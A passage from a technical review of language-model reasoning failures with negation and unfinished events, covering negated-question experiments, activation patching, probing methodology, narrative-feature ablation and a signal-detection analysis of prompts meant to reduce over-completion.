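On the factual pairs, the larger models usually did better, contrary to the 2023 result. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the choice of models, their fine-tuning or their general improvement since then may explain the difference. The trend was much weaker for captions, where the 22B Mistral model did far worse than the 12B one.

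Negation may lower scores partly because it makes memorized items unfamiliar. The Qwen models did unusually well on the English captions without negation, which closely resemble a popular public benchmark, but not on the negated versions or the translations. The researchers wonder whether Qwen's training data included the benchmark.

Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer for 90% of the factual pairs when the verb changed from "premiered" to "didn't premiere", yet it affirmed 55% of the cancelled events in the gazebo test. The comparison is rough because the negation is in the hypothesis in the factual pairs, while the cancellation is in the premise in the gazebo test. Still, a general failure to process negation is unlikely to explain the model's answers about the gazebo.

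### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Newer models do much worse when they have to produce an answer instead of judging one. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models ordinary questions and then the same questions with a negation added. If a model answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?", it should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", such as any other city.

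Their 105,048 question pairs come from six existing benchmarks and use four forms of negation: *not*, *n't*, *never* and *by no means*. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in the original form, so repeating the answer to the negated question was always an error. The table shows how often each model repeated its answer, calculated from the published rates at which answers changed. PopQA's questions are about real people and places, while PhantomWiki's are about invented people described only in the text supplied with the question.

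| Model | Repeated the answer, average over benchmarks | PopQA (real facts) | PhantomWiki (invented people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54% | 44% | 35% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 53% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 45% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37% | 32% | 30% |

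(The averages cover six benchmarks, or four for Llama and OLMo, which cannot process the images used in the other two.)

When models did change their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were still the right type, such as another city when the question was about a capital. The models were therefore responding, at least in part, to what the negated question asked for.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also filtered the questions and judged all the models' answers, including its own. This is not ideal, but in a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, its judgments about repetition matched the majority view of three human annotators 98% of the time.

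A bigger difficulty is that people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A reader might reasonably suspect a typo and answer "Madrid". A model that gives the same answer may have processed the "not" and then discounted it. Testing people on the same questions would show how natural that response is.

Two patterns suggest that the errors aren't just attempts to correct the question. First, models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Confidence should have made repetition less common if they used their knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude. Second, models tended to give the same answer to different negated questions. For example, a model might answer "Paris" whenever it is asked for a city that is not the capital of a given country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Gemma 3-12B repeated its original answer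 66% of the time when that was also its usual answer to negated questions, and 47% of the time when it was not.

The models repeated themselves about as often when they had no memorized facts to rely on, so the errors don't seem to come from strong memories overpowering the word "not". The averages over the eight models were 44% for PhantomWiki and 66% for SynthWorlds, which both use invented names, and 45% and 65% for the two benchmarks about real facts (all four figures calculated for this report). The model can't have learned in training who Vita Herrera's father-in-law is, because she doesn't exist. It finds the answer in the text and then fails to exclude it.

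### How a model moves from Madrid to Paris

Yoon and colleagues also examined what happens inside four of the open models, mostly Gemma 3-12B. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on both versions of a question, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

Most of the effect of "not" passes through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", before reaching the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There, "not" shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the shift helps cause the change in answer.

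The three changes that follow involve attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, and neurons, which can raise or lower the scores of particular words.

- Some heads that had been retrieving "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain", so "Madrid" loses support.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
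- Certain neurons raise a favoured candidate such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same few candidates whichever answer needs excluding.

None of these changes involves checking the new answer against the old one. The mechanism gives a correct result when "Madrid" loses enough support and the most likely answer happens to be another city.

When the model repeated itself, the same changes were weaker. One head's share of attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model did not suppress the original answer enough.

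Their interventions suggest that the neurons matter more than the heads. Removing what the selected heads brought from words like "Spain" changed only 5% of the repeated answers. Doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. So the failures may come more from weak support for an alternative than from weak suppression of the original answer. But the two are hard to separate, because the researchers had selected neurons that widened the gap between the alternative and the original answer, and a neuron can do that by lowering the score for "Madrid" or by raising the score for "Paris".

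Yoon and colleagues found mechanisms that suppress a negated concept and construct a replacement, and they attribute failures to these mechanisms being too weak. They contrast this account with a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, who also found such mechanisms but mainly blame failures on a separate shortcut in the model's late layers, which can override them. Both accounts imply that the word "not" affects the model's processing even when its answer is wrong.

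### Training a stronger correction

If negation moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough, training could make it go further. Yoon and colleagues' method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), does this with the scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. For each pair of questions, the target scores are:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

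When β is 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated question. A larger β amplifies any change the negation caused. The method uses the smallest β at which another word beats the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence.

Suppose, using invented scores, that a model scores Madrid 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and Madrid 8 and Paris 7 on the negated one. The negation narrows the gap, but Madrid still scores higher. If the required margin is half the original gap of 4, Paris must lead by 2. Setting β to 2 gives Madrid 10 + 2 × (−2) = 6 and Paris 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which is exactly that margin. The model then trains towards these scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without negation.

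The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA and tested it on the other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and with unlikelihood training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which both push the model away from its original answer.

| Training | Changed its answer | Changed to the right kind of answer | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
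| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Diversity here is the share of answers in a category that differ from the most common one. Supervised fine-tuning largely taught the model to give a stock reply. Unlikelihood training and DPO got rid of "Madrid", but often replaced it with something that wasn't a city. ALiT avoided both faults, and the model's average score on four general tests barely changed (78.0% before training, 77.7% after).

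ALiT did not stop the model from favouring particular answers. In a separate breakdown of cases where the original answer was also the model's favourite, ALiT raised the rate at which the model changed its answer only from 34% to 40%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 19%. These results also do not show that the trained model would do better on the gazebo example, because the training rewards giving a different answer, while the example requires an inference from a storm.

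### Neither local events nor social venues

Another recent test, *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026), brings plausibility and negation into direct conflict. Each of its multiple-choice questions has four options, and each option combines two statements. One question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are and asks where he might go. With "and", a correct option is "local events and social venues". With "neither/nor", the correct option has to combine two implausible places, as in "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks".

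These are the models' scores without worked examples, as macro-F1, which averages performance over the answer options:

| Model | And | Or | Neither/nor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 | 68.9 | 12.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on "neither/nor" was 13.9%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so it favored wrong options. It probably did so because they contained plausible statements. An option containing "local events" looks like a sensible place for Sammy if "neither" is overlooked. This is close to what we would expect if a prior were outweighing the text.

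Models also made errors in applying the logical operator itself. When Junias and Pacheco supplied the correct plausibility of both statements, leaving only the "and", "or" or "neither/nor" to apply, accuracy was still only 52–69%. Priors could not have distorted the models' plausibility judgments at that stage, because the models no longer had to make any.

The answer key is less reliable for "neither/nor" than for the other operators. Human annotators confirmed only 73.6% of the "neither/nor" labels, compared with 89.2% for "and". In a small trial, people got seven out of ten "neither/nor" items right. Bad labels can't explain a score of 13, though, because someone who answered every item sensibly would still agree with roughly three-quarters of the key. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 89.5, so the model can learn the task, although some of that gain may come from learning how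 the researchers constructed the options.

### A prior or a negation problem?

Invented content helps separate the effect of priors from faulty logic. Priors about carpenters or capitals can't explain errors about made-up people and facts, so errors that persist there need another cause. This suggests that the repeated answers in Yoon and colleagues' experiment are mostly failures to apply the negation, since the models repeated what they had just read about invented people as readily as facts about Spain learned in training. Higher confidence in an answer makes this failure more likely, but that confidence can come from the supplied text. The "neither/nor" results look more mixed, because the models appear both to favor plausible statements and to have separate difficulty with the operator.

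The cancelled gazebo doesn't clearly belong to either group. The model could have overridden the text because it expected success, or because it failed to infer from a wrecked frame that there was no gazebo. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest accuracy on cancelled events of Ma and Miyao's seven models, but it repeated itself more than any other model in Yoon and colleagues' test. One model can't establish a general pattern, but we would not expect this result if a single weakness with negation caused both the errors on cancelled events and the repetition.

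Three premises would help to separate these explanations, each paired with the plain claim that the person completed the action:

- The gardener was daxing the hedge but never daxed it.
- The carpenter was building a gazebo but never built it.
- The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm wrecked the frame while it still had no roof.

"The gardener daxed the hedge" contradicts the first premise whatever "daxing" means, so a model that answers "True" has failed to apply "never". If it gets the gardener right but still answers that the carpenter built the gazebo he "never built", its priors about building are the more likely cause. If it is wrong only in the storm example, it can apply an explicit denial but either hasn't inferred what follows from the storm or hasn't given that inference enough weight.

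## Do a model's internal states hold the distinction that its answers miss?

A model that answers "True" about the unfinished gazebo may be unable to distinguish building from having built. It may also register the difference somewhere in its internal activity and answer "True" anyway. Ma and Miyao argue for the second possibility, roughly as follows:

1. Inside a model, an event in progress ("was building") has a different representation from the completed event ("built").
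2. The model's answers do not respect this difference.
3. So the fault lies in how the model decides on an answer and not in how it represents the event.

They also suggest that the model answers wrongly because, at the moment of decision, a strong prior about reaching goals outweighs what it has represented. This is a further claim, since a decision can go wrong for other reasons.

The second premise is fairly safe to assume for the six models that answered "True" to nearly every open item. The evidence for the first premise comes from a different model, which was not given the test.

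### The comparison with BERT

A language model represents a word in context as a vector, a long list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ma and Miyao took the vectors for phrases such as "was building" and "built" from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. For each of their four classes of telic verb, they compared the similarity of the two forms with the TBR_C for that class.

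If models over-complete because they confuse the two forms, they should do it most with verbs whose two forms have the most similar vectors. Ma and Miyao found the opposite, though the figures changed between versions of the paper:

| Measure | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Median similarity, motion verbs | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Median similarity, creation verbs | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between similarity and TBR_C | −0.97 | −0.93 |
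| p-value | 0.03 | 0.07 |

They wrote in the first version that this "confirms" a failure of reasoning rather than of encoding, but they only hypothesise it in the latest version.

The more cautious wording is right, because each correlation rests on four points, one per verb class. With four points, the p-value always equals one minus the correlation's absolute value, so even a correlation of 0.94 would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A rough 95% interval for the latest figure, calculated for this report, runs from nearly −1 to about +0.3. The motion verbs, of which there are only eight, account for about two-thirds of the variation in TBR_C between the classes (also calculated here). Comparing the 100 verbs individually would have used the same data much better.

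But a larger sample would not fix the problem with the choice of model. BERT gave none of the answers the argument is meant to explain. It learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama and the other six models learned to predict the next word from the text before it. So BERT might separate "was building" from "built" even if Llama does not, or the other way round.

Even if Llama's vectors showed the same pattern, they would not show that Llama represents one sentence's failure to entail the other, which is what the argument needs. "Was running" and "ran" also differ in form, yet "was running" entails "ran". The published comparison covers only telic verbs, so we can't tell whether "was building" is any further from "built" than "was running" is from "ran". If the distances are about the same, they probably reflect grammar. Cosine similarity is also symmetrical,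 so it can't show that an entailment holds in only one direction. "The carpenter built a gazebo" entails that he was building one at some point, but "the carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't entail that he built one.

The comparison does not support the simplest explanation based on confusion, that models infer completion too often because they represent the two verb forms as similar. The first premise is also very likely true in a weak sense, since a model that could not distinguish "was building" from "built" would predict English poorly.

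Some direct evidence supports the weak sense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), classifiers recovered grammatical aspect from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with F1 scores above 90%. They could do this from the first layer, where the model has not yet combined each word with its neighbours. That makes the result less impressive, because the text itself marks aspect with endings such as "-ing". Whether an event has an endpoint (its telicity) is harder to recover. According to the review of earlier work in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* (2026), BERT and its relative RoBERTa infer some patterns of telicity, particularly those tied to explicit words.

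### How to probe the model that gives the answers

Because Ma and Miyao's models are open-weight, anyone can record their activations while they answer the gazebo question. The standard tool for interpreting these is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. A linear probe has the form

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector at one layer and one word, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. In the gazebo example, *p* could be the probability that the event has a built-in endpoint. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might work out telicity from the words by itself, and we would then learn little about the model from its success.

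The experimenter first has to choose which word's vector to probe. A model like Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector at "building" cannot reflect "a gazebo", which comes later. Since telicity depends on the object, the probe needs the vector at "gazebo" or a later word. The last word of the prompt is a sensible choice because the model forms its answer there.

Next, the experimenter should test the probe on verbs that were not in its training data. Otherwise it can memorise that *build* is telic and *run* is not. ImperfectiveNLI's 200 verbs would make five groups of 40, with all the sentences for a verb in the same group. The probe would be trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) groups its data by question in the same way, because activations from a single chain of reasoning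 resemble one another.

The probe's score needs a higher baseline than the 50% that guessing would give if half the items are telic. On these verb lists, a rule that only checks for an object would comfortably beat 50%, and sentence length might too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests. It therefore removed from the activations whatever length could predict linearly, and trained the probe on the remainder. Pairs such as *swim in the lake* and *swim across the lake* would control for both cues, because neither phrase has a direct object and both are four words long.

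Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check, which is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. A coin toss decides each verb's label, which stays the same wherever the verb appears. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it has enough capacity to memorise verbs, so its success on the real labels is little evidence that the model's states hold the distinction. The coin-toss labels of held-out verbs should be unpredictable. If the probe predicts them better than chance, information has leaked between the training verbs and the held-out verbs.

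Even a probe that passes all these checks would only have detected telicity. In ImperfectiveNLI, the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when the verb is atelic, so no probe trained on those items can distinguish entailment from the lack of an endpoint. Adding premises such as "The carpenter finished building a gazebo" would separate the two, because the event is telic and the entailment holds.

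No published study appears to have run this test on ImperfectiveNLI's models. A failure would also be hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that when a linear probe scores poorly, the model may lack the information or may store it in a form the probe cannot detect.

### Do probes know more than the answers show?

Researchers have compared probes with answers on other tasks, and the results depend heavily on the baseline.

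McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, studied two kinds of resemblance between texts. Rhetorical parallels were phrases with matching structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". Narrative parallels were short stories that illustrate the same proverb with different characters and settings. For each text, the task was to rank the true parallels above other candidates. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 models, and also prompted models to score each candidate out of ten.

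In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes, so the constraint came from training rather than being set by the model. He then tested whether probes could predict, before the model wrote anything, which of the five ingredients a recipe would omit.

| Task and measure | Best probe | Simple baseline | The model's own answers |
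|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical parallels (ranking score, 0 to 1) | 0.93 | 0.98, distance in the text | 0.17–0.18 |
| Narrative parallels (ranking score, 0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.32, cosine similarity | 0.35 |
| Omitted ingredients (accuracy) | 83.8% | 77.4%, how often each is omitted | 87.8% |

The rhetorical result seems to directly support Ma and Miyao's argument. A probe on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did very well, but the same model did terribly when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the structure is present in the model's internal states but that instructions fail to elicit it.

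The baseline column makes this doubtful. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a classifier using only the distance between phrases did better than the probe. Adding the activations raised the classifier's score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845, so the probe may mostly have detected position. The prompted models could not use position because the researchers shuffled the candidates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 0.90, so the task can be done from the wording. But when the Llama models had to choose the better match of two candidates, they were right only 45–49% of the time on either task. They may simply have been unable to score 20 candidates in the required format.

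On narrative parallels, the probes did as badly as the prompted Llama models, which gives no sign that Llama's internal states hold the distinction its answers miss. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82.

In the recipe study, the probe's 83.8% accuracy was only 6.4 points above the 77.4% that comes from guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient. That baseline is fairer than the 65% from always guessing the more common outcome overall, because recipes omitted garlic 19% of the time and heavy cream 94% of the time. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that even this may come from recognising the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not it is banned.

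Those omission rates also conflict with the compliance rate Agarwal reports after fine-tuning, when about 90% of recipes left out all five ingredients. A model that puts garlic in 81% of its recipes can leave out all five in at most 19%. It is therefore unclear which model's behaviour the probe was predicting.

How much a model seems to know depends a good deal on how it is asked. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, the reply predicted the recipe 87.8% of the time, better than the probe did. But when asked to list the ingredients they avoided, the fine-tuned models named well under one of the five on average, fewer than the model had named before training.

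Probing the gazebo items has the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B answered "True" to 98 of the 100 open telic items, so a probe trained to predict its answers could score 98% by always predicting "True", without using the activations.

### Why a readable feature may go unused

Two other studies report clearer gaps between what a probe can recover from a model and what the model answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) took trials on which a model had chosen the wrong candidate and trained a probe to identify the right one from the model's final layer. The probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

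*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is closer to the gazebo example because it includes items in which the correct causal direction goes against common sense. Probes recovered the direction at least 94% of the time, but the models confidently gave wrong answers in a Yes/No format. When the same models chose between options A and B, they were almost always right. This suggests a simple experiment that needs no access to activations, in which the model chooses between "The gazebo was certainly finished" and "The text leaves this open" to test whether it still assumes the gazebo was finished.

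Models learn to predict words, and telicity helps with that, for example in choosing between "in an hour" and "for an hour". A model could represent endpoints well for this purpose without connecting them to the labels "True" and "Unknown".

Answering correctly also requires the rule that, if an event has an endpoint, the progressive doesn't guarantee that anyone reached it. The experimenter gives a probe this rule by supplying the correct labels during training, but the model has to have learned it. Ma and Miyao's choice between representation and decision leaves out this possible source of error. A model might represent the endpoint well, have no strong prior about carpenters, and still answer "True" because it never learned what endpoints imply for entailment.

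A probe can also detect a feature at a layer where it does not affect the model's answer. Agarwal's linear probe was 4.2 points above its baseline at layer 24 of 32 but 9 points below it at the last layer. Information that is readable at an earlier layer may be gone, or stored differently, by the time the model produces its answer.

### Changing the feature to see whether the answer changes

Researchers have to alter a feature to find out whether a model uses it. Activation patching, the method that Yoon and colleagues applied to "not", copies activity from one run of a model into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers can patch whole layers, attention heads or single neurons.

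*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to logic problems with True or False answers. The researchers pair a prompt the model answers correctly with a minimally changed version that flips its answer. They track the probability of the correct label minus that of the opposite label.

For unfinished events, the natural measure is P("True") − P("Unknown"). Here is how it would work with invented numbers:

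| Run | P("True") | P("Unknown") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was swimming in the lake | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Anna was swimming across the lake | 0.20 | 0.78 | −0.58 |
| The "across" sentence, with the vector at "lake" copied from the "in" sentence | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Copying the vector closes 0.91 of the 1.40 gap, or 65%, so a large part of the difference between the two answers passes through that point. But the vector at "lake" carries more than telicity, so a more precise test would change it only along the direction that the probe found.

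This design needs a model whose answers differ between the two sentences. The larger Qwen2.5 models would probably qualify, but a model that answers "True" to both has no difference to restore. For such a model, the experimenter could push the vector further in the telic direction and check whether the probability of "True" falls. Another option is to copy activations from a run where the model reasons step by step into one where it answers at once, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did. On average, 17% of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the answer, and 28% did so for Qwen2.5-7B. Both are among Ma and Miyao's seven models.

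Any such experiment needs a control, because disturbing a model can improve its score by accident. The patching experiment in *Causal Tongue-Tie* used 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Scrambling the vector at the last layer corrected 13 of them (31%), but only because it biased the model towards "Yes". In the gazebo experiment, a random change of the same size would serve as one control and the running items as another. A change that makes the model less likely to answer that the gazebo was built should not make it less likely to answer that the athletes ran.

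The possible results would mean different things:

| Can a probe read telicity on new verbs? | Does changing it move the answer? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | The model may not represent telicity, or not in a linear form |
| Yes | No | The model represents it but doesn't use it for this answer |
| Yes | Yes, though "True" usually still wins | The model uses it, but something else outweighs it |

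Only the last row fits Ma and Miyao's account, in which a prior overrides the representation. They treat the last two rows as one, because in both the representation is fine and the answer is wrong. Even the last row would not show whether the stronger influence was an expectation about carpenters or a habit of answering "True". To find out, the experimenter would also need items that vary the expectation, such as the one about the toddler.

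Researchers disagree about how much patching can prove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a basis for "definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) follows a warning by Heimersheim and Nanda that a successful patch shows a causal contribution in one setup but does not fully explain how the model works. The second view is safer, if only because a patched network may be in a state that no real sentence would produce.

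### Are models "narrative engines"?

Ma and Miyao describe current models as "predictive narrative engines" rather than faithful logical reasoners. On this view, the model concludes that the gazebo was finished because it is continuing a story about a carpenter. They did not look for a narrative mechanism inside a model, but a later study did.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components that are more active when a text is more story-like. They rated story-likeness from 1 to 5 by averaging scores for agents, sequence of events and world-building. They examined attention heads, neurons and features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity into many parts, few of them active at once. They selected components whose activity correlated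 at 0.5 or higher with the ratings, then ablated them, removing their contribution.

Ablating the features had the clearest effect. They made up about 0.1% of Llama's features, but removing them lowered its stories' scores by 1.5 points for agency and 1.2 for events. Removing the same number of random features lowered each score by about 0.1 point. When the researchers removed only the features most closely tied to agency, a prompt for a story about repairing a bicycle produced something like a repair manual.

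They also tried six benchmarks. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing random features:

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of an English story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about personal stories (CosmosQA) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Preferring truths to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.8 | +2.5 |
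| Preferring replies faithful to a supplied text (FaithDial) | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Preferring replies that a source supports (BEGIN) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

(For Llama, the FaithDial and OpenBookQA changes are within the margin of error, as are both BEGIN changes.)

Language models do have components that help them predict stories, so "narrative" is more than a loose metaphor for part of their processing. But "engine" seems too strong. Llama chose the right story ending 85% of the time before the ablation and only a few percentage points less often after it, and its science answers hardly changed. The selected features may not include everything the model uses for narrative, but these results don't suggest that a model answers every question by constructing a story.

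The study also has no test of entailment or of unfinished events. Its closest test is FaithDial, which measures whether a model prefers a reply that sticks to the text. If narrative components made models ignore what they read, removing them should have improved that score. In Gemma, it got slightly worse. The TruthfulQA score did improve, but that benchmark tests for popular misconceptions rather than use of a supplied text. Liu and colleagues call the results on hallucination mixed. They also found that many of the automatic descriptions of their features mention only punctuation or grammar, so some of the "narrative" features may respond to a story's surface form.

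A direct test would remove these features from Llama and then give it ImperfectiveNLI. The study used the base model, so somebody would first have to check that the features work the same way in the instruction-tuned version that Ma and Miyao tested. If narrative expectation produces over-completion, removing the features should lower TBR_C more than a random ablation does, while the model should still answer "True" about the athletes. If both scores fell together, the ablation would only have made the model less willing to answer "True" overall.

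## Why do prompts that stop false completions cause valid inferences to be rejected?

Removing story-related features from a model might make it answer "True" less often for both valid and invalid inferences, without making it better at telling them apart. Prompts can have the same effect. Ma and Miyao tried three prompts meant to stop models from concluding that the carpenter finished the gazebo. The prompts worked on most models, but many of those models then also rejected the valid inference that athletes who were running had run.

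### What the three prompts ask for

Each prompt adds something to the strict logician instructions:

- The rule prompt explains the linguistics. It tells the model that "was building" does not imply completion, because building is directed at a goal, whereas "was running" does imply that running occurred.
- The step-by-step prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it gives a label. It asks whether the action has a defined endpoint, and then "Was it completed?"
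- The scenario prompt makes the model list three realistic situations in which the action occurs but the result in the hypothesis does not. The model then decides whether the hypothesis is necessarily true.

The scenario prompt is an attempt to stop the model from treating the actual world as one of Dowty's inertia worlds. The rule prompt gives the most direct help, since the model no longer needs to know the theory and only has to decide which kind of verb it is looking at. (Its four examples, *build*, *write*, *run* and *sing*, are also among the 200 test verbs, so for those it more or less supplies the answer.)

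These are the results for four of the seven models. An ideal model would score 1 on group D (the running items) and 0 on TBR_C.

| Model | Measure | Strict logician only | Rule | Step by step | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on D | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| | TBR_C | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on D | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| | TBR_C | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
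| Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy on D | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| | TBR_C | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Accuracy on D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| | TBR_C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With the scenario prompt, Llama and Gemma never answered "True" to an open item of either kind. Their answers were much like those of the imaginary answerer who doubts everything and gets 25% of the whole test right. Gemma got 26% and Llama 33% (calculated here from the published group scores).

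Ma and Miyao describe a consistent trade-off between reducing the bias and keeping valid inferences. That description fits the scenario prompt and, for most models, the step-by-step prompt. It fits the rule prompt less well, because five of the seven models still accepted at least 98 of the 100 running items with that prompt. Llama's over-completions fell from 98 to 45 without it losing any valid inferences.

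DeepSeek responded to neither the rule nor the scenarios, and Ma and Miyao call this "reasoning rigidity". But with the step-by-step prompt, it made 40 fewer over-completions and rejected only six more valid inferences.

### Telling events apart, and being ready to say "True"

A prompt can reduce over-completion by helping a model distinguish events like building a house from activities like running, or by making it more reluctant to answer "True" about anything. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two effects.

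We can think of each item as giving the model some support for "True". The running items give more support on average than the building items, but the amounts vary enough that the two groups overlap. The model answers "True" whenever the support passes a threshold. The distance between the groups determines how well the model distinguishes them, and the position of the threshold determines how readily it answers "True".

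A "True" about running counts as a hit, and a "True" about building counts as a false alarm. The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model does not distinguish the two kinds of item. The threshold, c, is 0 when it lies midway between the two groups, negative when the model is biased toward answering "True", and positive when the model is biased toward "False".

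For Qwen2.5-7B with the strict logician prompt alone:

d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.53) = 1.88 − 0.08 ≈ 1.8

c = −½ × (1.88 + 0.08) ≈ −1.0

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "True" answers and 1 to the number of items, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses this correction in a study of when models refuse requests. The table below, calculated for this report, applies the correction only where one of the two rates is 0 or 1, and marks those cells with an asterisk.

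| Model | Strict logician only | Rule | Step by step | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | d′ 0.0, c −2.1 | d′ 2.5, c −1.1 | d′ 0.8, c 0.0 | d′ 0.0, c 2.6* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | d′ 1.8, c −1.0 | d′ 1.9, c 0.4 | d′ 1.5, c 1.1 | d′ 0.6, c 2.3* |
| Gemma-2-9B | d′ 1.1, c −2.0* | d′ 1.4, c −0.5 | d′ 1.0, c 1.5 | d′ 0.0, c 2.6* |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | d′ 0.0, c −2.6* | d′ 0.0, c −2.6* | d′ 1.3, c −0.9 | d′ −0.6, c −2.3* |

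### Qwen became stricter, and Llama learned something

Leaving the scenario prompt aside, Qwen's d′ stays between 1.5 and 1.9 while its threshold rises from −1.0 to 0.4 and then to 1.1. With 100 items in each group, a d′ of this size has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way (calculated here, treating the verbs as a random sample), so the three values could easily be the same. We can check this by supposing that Qwen's d′ stayed at 1.8 and only its threshold moved:

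| Prompt | "True" about running, predicted | Actual | "True" about building, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 70% | 72% | 10% | 9% |
| Step by step | 42% | 37% | 2% | 3% |

The predictions are very close. Qwen seems to have learned little about verbs from either the rule or the reasoning, but both made it accept fewer inferences.

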